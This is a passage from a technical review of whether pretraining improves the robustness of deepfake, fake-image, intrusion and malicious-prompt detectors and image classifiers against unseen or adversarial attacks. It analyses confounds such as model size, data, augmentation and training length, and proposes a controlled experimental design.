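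Both detectors were then trained on real recordings and on fakes from six synthesis methods, with XLS-R fine-tuned along with the rest of its detector. One test added the effects of telephone transmission, and the other added audio compression and included fakes from more than 100 methods. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real recordings rejected. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

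| Added to both detectors | Transmission test, filters | Transmission test, XLS-R | Compression test, filters | Compression test, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.95% | 6.46% | 22.11% | 9.48% |
| Attention layer | 11.61% | 6.15% | 25.08% | 7.70% |
| Attention layer and distorted training audio | 7.87% | 1.00% | 25.38% | 3.69% |

The detector with XLS-R did better in every comparison, and the advantage didn't depend much on the rest of the detector. When Tak and colleagues replaced AASIST with a much simpler classifier, the error rates were still only 1.19% and 4.38%.

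The lowest error rates also relied on some knowledge of the test conditions. Tak and colleagues distorted the training audio differently for each test, using settings already known to suit that test. With the settings meant for the transmission test, the XLS-R detector's average error on the compression test rose from 3.69% to 7.32%. Pretraining on genuine speech did not by itself make the detector reliable on degraded audio. Without distorted training audio or the attention layer, it did worse than the filter-based detector in one of the seven transmission conditions (19.09% against 15.64%, in the best run of each).

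The experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, because XLS-R had learned from a great deal of outside speech and is also far larger than the layer it replaced. Tak and colleagues acknowledge both differences and agree that comparisons with detectors trained only on the challenge's own data are unfair. A test of pretraining alone would need a third detector, with the XLS-R architecture but random starting weights.

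### ASVspoof 5

*Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that low error rates on the 2019 challenge did not carry over to other attacks. The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, is harder. It has recordings from about 2,000 speakers and 32 attack algorithms. Eight of the algorithms appear only in the training data, eight only in the development data and 16 only in the final test.

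All the fake speech in the training data comes from text-to-speech systems, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The development data add voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, and the final test adds adversarial attacks. A team that tunes its detector on the development data has therefore already tuned it on examples of voice conversion, though not on examples from the particular systems in the test.

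The ASVspoof 5 challenge has two conditions. The closed condition bars outside data and pretrained models (*A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, 2026), and the open condition relaxes these limits. In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), Li, Xie and colleagues report an equal error rate of 20.45% in the closed condition and 9.36% in the open one.

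The difference suggests that outside resources help a great deal against new synthesis methods, but it does not isolate the effect of self-supervision. Each system combined several models, and the team also trained self-supervised models on audio that included faked speech. Self-supervision may therefore have contributed to the results in both conditions, and the open system may have gained from larger encoders and more data.

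*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) addresses the related task of checking both that a recording is genuine and that it comes from the claimed speaker. Its system, built on the pretrained encoder W2V-BERT 2.0, did better than every closed-condition entry and would have ranked second in the open condition. Closed-condition entrants couldn't use such an encoder, so beating them shows little about how well the rest of the system works. The attacks in the final test were new to the system, but its training had included all seven audio compression codecs used there.

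ASVspoof 5 also includes attacks optimised against detectors. The attackers didn't have the entrants' detectors, so they tuned their fakes to varying degrees against surrogate detectors, as Wang (2026) describes in the paper introducing the database. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) analysed 53 teams' results and found that performance fell under adversarial attacks. An attacker with a copy of the actual detector could presumably do more damage. Since many strong detectors share a few public encoders, a close surrogate may not be hard to build.

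### Generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images face the same problem whenever a new image generator appears. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) found that a detector trained on one kind of generator learned that generator's traces and classified everything else as real, including fakes from newer generators.

"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" used the frozen image encoder of CLIP, which had never been trained to tell real images from fake ones. It classified each new picture by comparing the picture's representation with those of known real and fake pictures. On kinds of generator absent from the training data, this simple method was 25.9 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier detector.

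This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the earlier detector also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet labels. CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many images, its encoder was larger, and it stayed frozen while the other network was fine-tuned. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain. The result also predates current image generators, so the gain may not hold for their images.

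A frozen public encoder also poses a security risk. Someone who suspects that a website uses CLIP to detect fakes could try the kind of encoder-only attack that Arakelyan and colleagues tested.

### Intrusions in network traffic

Intrusion detectors can pretrain on harmless traffic, which is plentiful, and then flag whatever looks unusual, so every attack is new to the encoder. *Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Koukoulis, Syrigos and Korakis, 2025) describes such a detector, built from a small transformer that reads up to the first 32 packets of a connection. Its contrastive pretraining pairs each connection with an altered copy, in which packets from another connection replace a continuous stretch of about 40% of the original packets. At test time, the detector compares each connection with the harmless ones in its training data and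 flags it if even the closest match is poor.

The experiments used four public datasets, in every combination of training and test data. The detector scored 93% to 99% AUROC, where guessing gives 50%, when the harmless training traffic came from the same dataset as the test data, and 55% to 94% when it came from a different one. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the attacks were hard to recognise, because the harmless traffic was unfamiliar too.

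Two simpler detectors help to show where the advantage came from. Both used summary statistics for each connection and the same kind of four-layer network. One learned from harmless traffic by contrastive pretraining, and the other learned from labelled attacks and harmless traffic. Averaged over the 12 tests on a different dataset, the scores were:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transformer on packets, self-supervised | 71.6% |
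| Simple network on summary statistics, self-supervised | 64.3% |
| Simple network on summary statistics, supervised | 59.3% |

Self-supervision is associated with a gain of five points, and switching to a transformer that reads individual packets is associated with another seven. The five-point gain isn't purely an effect of pretraining either, because the two simple detectors also differed in how they scored connections.

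In another experiment, Koukoulis and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning the same transformer on 0.1% of the labelled data, starting from either random or pretrained weights.

| Dataset | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| CTU-13 | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.0% | 93.4% |

The pretrained network did better every time, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. It had also seen much more harmless traffic, but using extra unlabelled data is normally the reason for pretraining. Koukoulis and colleagues did not hold out any attack types, so the labelled data could include the same types as the test. Their experiment had the best control but therefore didn't test new attacks, and none of the experiments that did had a similar control.

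*NetFlowGen* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also tested a pretrained traffic model on types of denial-of-service attack that were in its labelled training data.

### How two held-out attacks change a ranking

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* that ordinary contrastive learning is poorly suited to finding intrusions because it pushes harmless connections away from one another. Their method, CLAN, instead pulls all harmless connections together and pushes away copies with randomly replaced values, which stand in for attacks.

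CLAN had the highest average AUROC across 13 attack types in a comparison with seven other self-supervised methods and eight conventional anomaly detectors, all trained only on harmless traffic. However, the search for good settings apparently used validation data that contained 11 of the attack types, so only Heartbleed (which exploits a flaw in encryption software) and SQL injection (which targets databases) were absent from development. The table shows CLAN, the two best of the other self-supervised methods by overall average, and the two best anomaly detectors.

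| Detector | All 13 attack types | Without one slow denial-of-service attack | The two types absent from development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAN | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.947 |
| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 0.907 | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| DUAD (anomaly detector) | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| DAE-LR (anomaly detector) | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

Much of CLAN's lead over SimSiam comes from a single attack, on which CLAN scored 0.992 and SimSiam scored 0.542, barely better than guessing. On the two attack types not used in development, CLAN ranked below six of the seven other self-supervised methods. All eight self-supervised methods beat every conventional anomaly detector on those two types.

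That last comparison favours self-supervision, but the evidence is weak because the two attack types have very few examples and the methods used different architectures. In a later study by the same group, DUAD scored 0.936 on these two types, compared with 0.905 in the earlier one, so differences of about three points may be noise.

The later study, *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026), shows that a detector can do well on these attacks without pretraining. An ordinary supervised network, however, averaged 0.9996 on known attacks but only 0.534 on the two held-out types. It scored 0.072 on Heartbleed, meaning it nearly always rated the attack as less suspicious than harmless traffic.

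The new method, CLAD, also trains on known attacks, but it learns a compact representation only for harmless traffic and doesn't group the attacks together. It averaged 0.997 on the two held-out types. When set to catch 95% of those attacks, it raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless connections, compared with 50% for the supervised network and 12% for DUAD. The training objective can therefore make a large difference on new attacks, at least on these two small classes. Researchers who compare a pretrained detector only with an ordinary supervised one could easily credit pretraining with an improvement that a better objective would also have produced.

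All these experiments used recorded traffic, in which nobody had adjusted the attacks to the detector.

### Leaked data in encrypted traffic

Other pretrained encoders analyze encrypted traffic, usually to identify the application or website behind it. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found that these encoders' published accuracies of up to 98% depended heavily on how researchers had split the data.

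Many studies assigned individual packets to the training or test set at random, so packets from the same connection ended up in both. Each connection numbers its data from a random starting point, and its packets have numbers close to one another. A model can use those numbers to match a test packet to a training packet from the same connection and copy its label, without having to learn anything about the website.

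Zhao and colleagues examined the effect in detail for ET-BERT, a traffic encoder modelled on the language model BERT. The task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet belonged to.

| Split and change to the experiment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| The same, but starting from random weights | 97.1% |
| The same as the first row, with identifying numbers and timestamps scrambled in the test only | 19.5% |
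| The same as the first row, with them scrambled in training too | 52.2% |
| Whole connections kept on one side of the split | 28.0% |
| Whole connections kept on one side, with the encoder frozen | 10.9% |

Pretraining added 0.3 points with the leaky split. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ET-BERT's pretraining is mostly useless, but this comparison alone can't prove that, because a shortcut that gives 97% accuracy leaves little room for even useful features to help. A more informative test would compare against a model trained from random weights, using a split that never puts packets from the same connection in both the training and test sets. The frozen encoder's 10.9% accuracy does suggest that its features contained little information about the websites.

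Zhao and colleagues' encoder, trained to answer questions about unencrypted packet headers, reached 71.0% when frozen. Conventional decision-tree methods did even better with the same header information.

One of the six tasks in the study was to separate malware traffic from harmless traffic. All six pretrained encoders had at least 97.6% accuracy on it, even when they were frozen and no connection was split between the training and test data. This doesn't show that they can detect new kinds of attack, because the study didn't hold out any malware families. The task was also too easy to distinguish good encoders from poor ones.

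Later work suggests that pretraining on encrypted traffic can help after all. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) put each connection entirely in either the training or the test data and hid the addresses. Their encoder, AlignTraffic, beat conventional methods on four tasks by 6 to 31 points of macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight.

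Most of the useful information was in the first of the five packets, which contains readable details about how the connection was set up. Shuffling that packet's contents cut accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling the other four cut it only to 89.0%. In classifying single packets from the same dataset, most of which lack those details, AlignTraffic scored 25.0% and conventional methods scored 63.7%.

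These results concern applications and websites, so they don't show that AlignTraffic would recognise a new attack. But they suggest that if an attack differs from harmless traffic only in its encrypted content, more pretraining on those bytes is unlikely to reveal it.

### Text

Detectors of malicious prompts almost always build on a pretrained language model. Some, including the prompt-leakage detector, do very well on held-out attack families, but a high score alone isn't enough to tell whether it comes from pretraining, the labelled examples or the similarity between the attacks.

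*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares pretrained models of different sizes on several text classification tasks, including models from the Pythia family, which all learned from the same text. Without adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked examples, larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to improve, although they used more computation overall.

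The study by Howe and colleagues separates the effects of model size and pretraining data better than most of the speech and image studies do. It also concerns optimised attacks, in which the attacker searches for text that makes the classifier fail. These attacks succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. A larger pretrained model may well recognise more kinds of malicious prompt, but these results give little reason to expect that size alone will stop an attacker who keeps searching.

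## Which other differences can be mistaken for an effect of pretraining?

Pretrained models often also differ in size, data or training recipe from the models they are compared with. Such a difference is a confound if it affects robustness by itself. Suppose a pretrained classifier with 300 million weights has 50% robust accuracy, and an unpretrained one with 25 million weights has 40%. The ten-point gap could come from pretraining, size or both, and testing on more images wouldn't show which. A confound can also hide an effect. If the unpretrained model were larger, the two might have the same robust accuracy even though pretraining helps.

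Uncontrolled differences are common. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models and large pretrained ones, audited the 12 comparisons it relied on most. Only four controlled or reported the amount of computation. Four gave one side an advantage in information or pretraining data that the original study had not controlled or fully disclosed.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

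Early studies reported that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies had compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, to a transformer with about 86 million. The training data, training length and augmentation (random alterations of the training images) also differed.

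Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 reduced both accuracies to zero. The table shows the results after adversarial training at that radius.

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
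|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to individual numbers between its layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which creates a sharp corner in the function, while GELU is a smooth alternative. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU closed its whole nine-point gap with the transformer under AutoAttack, so the transformer's advantage came from its activation function, which a convolutional network can use just as well.

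The two training recipes still differed. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimiser and became unstable with DeiT-S's strong augmentation. DeiT-S trained with the ResNet recipe, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. Using one recipe for both models can therefore also be unfair if it suits only one of them.

A difference in augmentation alone can make one architecture or pretraining method look much more robust than another. In another test, on models without adversarial training, the attacker pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under the attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but adding CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%. Self-supervised pretraining also tends to use heavy augmentation,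 so a supervised model trained without heavy augmentation is a poor comparison.

The tie between the adversarially trained networks also didn't extend to unseen attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* tested Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 (judging by its accuracy, the GELU version) and their transformer on ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which neither was trained against. The two were only one point apart on the ℓ∞ attack, but the transformer had 41.4% accuracy under ℓ2 and 21.8% under ℓ1, compared with 18.2% and 3.9% for the ResNet-50. The transformer's lead on the unseen attacks could have come from its architecture, its optimiser or its augmentation.

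Bai and colleagues found a lasting advantage for transformers on unusual natural images and attributed it to the transformer's design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later called for reassessing that comparison.

### The first layer can matter more than pretraining

Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into separate square patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* replaced this first layer with a few convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. It trained each network from random weights for 50 passes against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, first with the old first layer and then with the new one. The ℓ2 radius was 2 and the ℓ1 radius was 75.

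| Network | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

Giving ConvNeXt-T a new first layer added half a point on the attack used in training and about 11 points on the unseen ℓ2 attack. If only the pretrained model in a comparison had this layer, a researcher could easily credit pretraining with those 11 points.

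The same experiments also tested pretraining. The next table shows how many points each network gained when adversarial training started from weights pretrained on clean, labelled ImageNet images instead of random weights.

| Network | First layer | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Old | +4.5 | +13.5 | +10.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | New | +4.6 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Old | +7.2 | +17.5 | +13.0 |
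| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | New | +8.3 | +6.2 | +3.1 |
| ViT-S | Old | +7.3 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| ViT-S | New | +9.9 | +7.9 | +2.8 |

These results are unusually direct evidence for claim C, because neither training stage included ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks and pretraining used the same set of images as adversarial training. Pretraining helped against the unseen attacks in five of the six cases. However, the pretrained networks had also trained for longer in total. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the first layer. For ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 accuracy was 28.9% with neither change, 40.2% with only the new first layer, 42.4% with only pretraining, and 42.4% with both, so the new layer and pretraining may correct much the same weakness.

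Pretraining can also change which training recipes work. ConvNeXt trained well with heavy augmentation when it started from pretrained weights, but failed to train with it when it started from random weights. If a team gives each model the best recipe that works for it, the pretrained model will get heavier augmentation, and part of its gain will come from that. That part is a practical benefit of pretraining, but it doesn't show that the pretrained features resist attacks better.

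### Model size and data

Larger models usually train on more data, so comparisons of public models tend to mix the effects of size and data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test images without using the models' gradients, for example with geometric masks, colour changes or blur. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change but got wrong after it.

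When they considered data alone, ten times as many images went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But data and model size had a correlation of 0.59. Fitting both together gave:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

When the formula includes model size, ten times as much data lowers the predicted success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lower it by 12.53 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore have come from model size.

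Size may also explain differences that look like effects of pretraining. The average success rate was 34.3% for supervised models and 27.9% for image-text models such as CLIP. The geometric mean of the listed sizes was about 340 million weights for the image-text models and about 113 million for the supervised ones. The formula predicts a gap of about six points from that difference in size alone, close to the observed 6.4. This is a rough estimate, partly because the sizes given for CLIP models seem to include the text encoder.

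*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) compared public encoders in more than 1,500 training runs. Supervised encoders did best on most ordinary tasks, but mainly because the best of them had trained on larger datasets. With similar amounts of data, self-supervised and image-text encoders did better than supervised ones at classification. Under attack on ImageNet, every self-supervised encoder beat the supervised encoders with the same architecture. The table gives some results under a 20-step PGD attack.

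| Architecture | Pretraining | Clean | ℓ∞, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 79.15% | 27.08% |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 23.04% |
| ViT-B | Self-supervised (MoCoV3), ImageNet-1k | 82.85% | 55.44% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 83.88% | 55.31% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 85.87% | 53.78% |

Changing the architecture and its training recipe can affect accuracy under attack as much as changing the kind of pretraining. Self-supervision doubled ViT-B's accuracy under attack, but a supervised ConvNeXt-B of about the same size did equally well. Using ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times as large as the usual ImageNet-1k, raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

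Goldblum and colleagues probably used too weak an attack to settle the ranking. They measured 28.8% accuracy for a supervised ResNet-50 at a radius of 1/255, whereas Çağatan and colleagues measured 0.3% under 40-step PGD at what is presumably the same radius. Different training recipes may explain part of this gap, but masked gradients could too.

### Forty pretrained encoders under adversarial fine-tuning

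*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers more combinations of design choices than any of these studies. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained encoders on six small image datasets, using every combination of three kinds of fine-tuning and two training methods (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), which produced 1,440 classifiers. It tested each one on clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and random damage, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

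The paper ranks the 80 combinations of encoder and loss by how many others each one beats across the datasets and tests. The table shows the winner for each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Highest-ranked combination | Its average accuracy over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 50 passes | ConvNeXt-B, supervised on ImageNet-22k, TRADES | 66% |
| Whole network, 5 passes | ConvNeXt-T, adversarially pretrained, TRADES | 20% |
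| Head only, 50 passes | DeiT-S, adversarially pretrained, ordinary adversarial training | 30% |

Adversarially pretrained encoders took the top four places after five passes and the top eight when only the head was trained. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. They seem to help most when the developer can't change the encoder much, but the winning accuracies of 20% and 30% are too low for most uses. The five-pass runs also made only about five to 35 weight updates, because the training sets had about 1,000 to 7,000 images and the batch size was 1,042.

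Differences in data can explain much of the supervised encoders' lead after 50 passes. All five adversarially pretrained encoders had used ImageNet-1k, while the winner had used the much larger ImageNet-22k. With the same ConvNeXt-B architecture and TRADES, average accuracy was:

- 66.0% after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k
- 64.7% after image-text pretraining on two billion web images
- 55.4% after adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1k
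- 54.7% after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k

With the same pretraining images, adversarial pretraining was slightly ahead when TRADES was used, but two points behind with ordinary adversarial training. More pretraining data didn't always help, either. With TRADES, ViT-B did 11 points worse after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k than on ImageNet-1k.

The benchmark is a poor test of self-supervision. It includes 20 plain supervised encoders but only four that learned from images alone. All four are transformers, so their average mixes the effects of self-supervision and architecture. The fairest comparison is between ViT-B encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned with TRADES. The supervised encoder averaged 41.7%, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden patches) 36.4%, and DINO 17.8%. The two self-supervised methods differ so much that a third could plausibly beat the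 supervised encoder.

The choice of loss had a large effect too. Replacing TRADES with ordinary adversarial training lowered the winning ConvNeXt-B's average by 13 points. The paper also suggests that fine-tuning an adversarially pretrained encoder with a different loss than in pretraining can improve results, but its data can't separate the effect of switching losses from the advantage of TRADES itself. All five such encoders were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was better overall.

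Each combination got the same 140 minutes to search for good settings, so a small, fast network could try many more settings than a large, slow one. The paper justifies the fixed search time as closer to practice, where computing time is also limited. It could have lowered the scores of some larger encoders, but it can't easily explain why large ones did best.

The summary score is not a pure measure of protection against unseen attacks. Two of its five parts are clean accuracy and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack used in fine-tuning, and these can reverse a ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* gives figures for two models that show how:

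| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Sum of all four | Sum of ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, old first layer, 300 passes | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 | 173.9 | 52.9 |
| Bai and colleagues' transformer | 66.6 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 166.4 | 63.2 |

ConvNeXt-T has the higher total, but the transformer is better against both unseen attacks.

The attacks may also have been weaker than standard AutoAttack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* seems to have run only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each image, rotating through them, instead of running all four. If so, its robust accuracies are too high, possibly by more for some encoders than for others.

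### Matching compute, training length and data

Adversarial pretraining with seven attack steps per image takes about eight times as much compute per pass as clean pretraining. If both encoders make 200 passes through the same images, the adversarial one therefore uses about eight times the compute. To match that compute, a team could give the clean encoder about 1,600 passes. It could instead give the clean encoder 200 passes through about eight times as many images, but then the data would differ.

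Comparing encoders after equal passes over the training images shows what the attacks add, while comparing them at equal compute shows which method makes better use of a fixed budget. *LeVJEPA* (2026), which proposes a way to pretrain video encoders, made both comparisons for clean accuracy. With equal passes, its method roughly tied with a leading rival on ImageNet while using between a sixth and a twentieth of the compute. With equal compute, it led by 7.6 points.

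Comparing a pretrained model with an unpretrained one raises the same problem, because pretraining adds to the total training. The team can give both models the same adversarial training, then test a second unpretrained model that trains longer, until its total compute matches the pretrained model's. If the pretrained model beats both unpretrained models, longer training is a much less likely explanation.

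Retraining every encoder gives the cleanest comparison. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) does this with the same source data, encoder architecture, resolution and number of weight updates. When retraining costs too much, public models sometimes provide a substitute:

- *SEMASIA* (2026) pairs public models that differ in one pretraining choice, such as whether augmentation was used.
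- *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) includes an encoder that matches another in every respect except that it had one-eleventh of the pretraining data. This gives a direct estimate of how much the data matters.

### Checkpoints and heads

A checkpoint is a saved version of a network from some point in its training, and the rule for choosing it can favour one model because of robust overfitting. This may have happened when Chen and colleagues chose by clean accuracy. In John and Behmanush's experiments, the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy came after 17 passes through one dataset and 60 through another, even though the type of network was the same. It is fairer to choose each model's checkpoint by its robust accuracy on held-out images, using the training attack and never the unseen test attack. Researchers who use public encoders, as Çağatan and colleagues did, can't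 control how the pretraining checkpoint was chosen.

The head and its training can also change a ranking. Goldblum and colleagues found that transformers gain more than convolutional networks from fine-tuning the whole network, so a test that freezes every encoder tends to favour convolutional ones. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, one ConvNeXt-B ranked first after 50 passes of full fine-tuning, 57th after five, and 18th with a frozen encoder.

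### Why not match clean accuracy?

Pretraining often improves robust accuracy partly by improving clean accuracy. Some comparisons adjust for clean accuracy, for example by including only models with equal clean accuracy, because a model with higher clean accuracy has more correct answers to lose. This adjustment also removes the part of pretraining's benefit that comes from higher clean accuracy.

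For ConvNeXt-T with the old first layer, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 69.4% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 37.1% to 41.6%. Of the images the unpretrained network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 58% correctly under attack. If the pretrained network had kept the same share, its ℓ∞ accuracy would have been 40.2%, so about 3.1 of the 4.5 points came with the higher clean accuracy. Adjusting for clean accuracy would reduce the gain to 1.4 points, although the pretrained network classifies 4.5 points more of the attacked images correctly. On the unseen ℓ2 attack, by the same calculation, only 2.4 of the 13.5 points came with the higher clean accuracy.

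Matching clean accuracy can also introduce new confounds. Bai and colleagues had to use a ResNet with twice as many weights to match the accuracy of DeiT-S after 300 passes. Stopping a pretrained model early to lower its accuracy would instead create a difference in training length. Even equal clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the patch test, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were 0.1 points apart on clean images, but augmentation still gave DeiT-S a 28-point lead under attack.

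### Confounds and their controls

| Difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A better first layer or activation function can look like a benefit of pretraining | Use the same architecture throughout, then repeat the test with a second one |
| Model size | Pretrained models are often larger, which usually favours them | Match the number of weights, or compare the methods at several sizes |
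| Amount of data | Extra images can raise or lower robustness | Pretrain the compared models on the same images |
| Source of data | Pretraining images that resemble the test images give an advantage | Use one source, remove overlaps and add a test set unlike the pretraining data |
| Training length | The pretrained model may simply have trained for longer | Compare once with equal passes and once with equal compute |
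| Augmentation | Random alterations may resemble the test attack, or work only with pretrained weights | Give both models the same augmentation, and also test each without it |
| Loss and optimiser | A recipe may suit only one of the models | Test every kind of pretraining with every loss, and tune the optimiser for each |
| Tuning effort | The model with more trials is more likely to find good settings | Give each model the same number of trials, and report the time used |
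| Choice of checkpoint | Choosing by clean accuracy, or always taking the last version, can penalise one model | Choose by robust accuracy on held-out images under the training attack |
| Head | Large head weights can cancel the benefit of a stable encoder, and freezing can favour one architecture | Use the same head and training method, and test both frozen and fine-tuned encoders |
| Clean accuracy | It can account for part of a gain, but adjusting for it can hide a real benefit | Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of correct answers kept, without forcing clean accuracy to match |

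## How should a fair test be designed and analysed?

A fair test starts with a written claim. The team then trains several versions of one classifier that differ only in their pretraining, repeats each with different random seeds, and attacks them all in the same way. The step teams most often skip is repeating the pretraining itself, although much of the random variation in the final result can come from it.

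### Write the claim down first

Suppose the road-sign team wants to test claim C. It might write:

> Two ResNet-50s are given the same adversarial training on road signs, against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. One starts from weights pretrained without labels on ImageNet, and the other starts from random weights. The pretrained network is at least two percentage points more accurate under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2.

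This specifies the encoder, the pretraining images, the attack used in training, the unseen attack and the comparison. It also sets the smallest gain that would count as a success, so the team can't later claim one from a gain of 0.3 points.

The team pretrains on ImageNet because its labels make a supervised comparison possible. The team then trains on 18,000 of its 20,000 labelled sign pictures, keeps 2,000 for development and collects 10,000 new ones for the final test. For a classifier that is right about half the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test pictures and 0.5 with 10,000. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of calculation with results on three real classification tasks and found a good match.

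Testing every classifier on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise. If on 10% of the pictures exactly one of two classifiers is right, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 pictures and 0.3 with 10,000.

### Five arms

An arm is one version of the training, repeated several times. All five arms use the same architecture.

| Arm | Pretraining | Why it is there |
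|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Random initial weights | Baseline |
| 2. None, trained longer | Random initial weights, with the same total compute as arm 3 | Tests whether longer training explains a gain |
| 3. Clean | Self-supervised on ImageNet, without attacks | The main subject of claims A and C |
| 4. Adversarial | As arm 3, with ℓ∞ attacks | Shows what the attacks in pretraining add |
| 5. Supervised | The same ImageNet pictures with labels, without attacks | Tests whether leaving out the labels matters |

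The team then trains each arm on road signs in two ways, on clean pictures and under ℓ∞ attack. In the clean version, the team tests the pretrained encoders both frozen and fine-tuned, because fine-tuning can erase their resistance to attacks.

Arm 3 also uses far more pictures than arms 1 and 2. To separate the effect of the extra pictures from that of pretraining, the team could repeat the experiment with pretraining on the 18,000 sign pictures alone, much as Chen and colleagues did with CIFAR-10.

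Matching arm 3's compute may require training arm 2 for a very long time. Contrastive pretraining on two copies of 1.28 million pictures for 200 passes processes 512 million pictures. Adversarial training on the signs for 50 passes, with ten attack steps per picture, takes about as much compute as processing 10 million. Arm 2 would therefore need about 2,600 passes under attack instead of 50. It would probably overfit long before then, so the team should save versions throughout training and keep the one with the best robust accuracy on the development pictures. If that version comes from, say, pass 150, longer training is unlikely to explain arm 3's lead.

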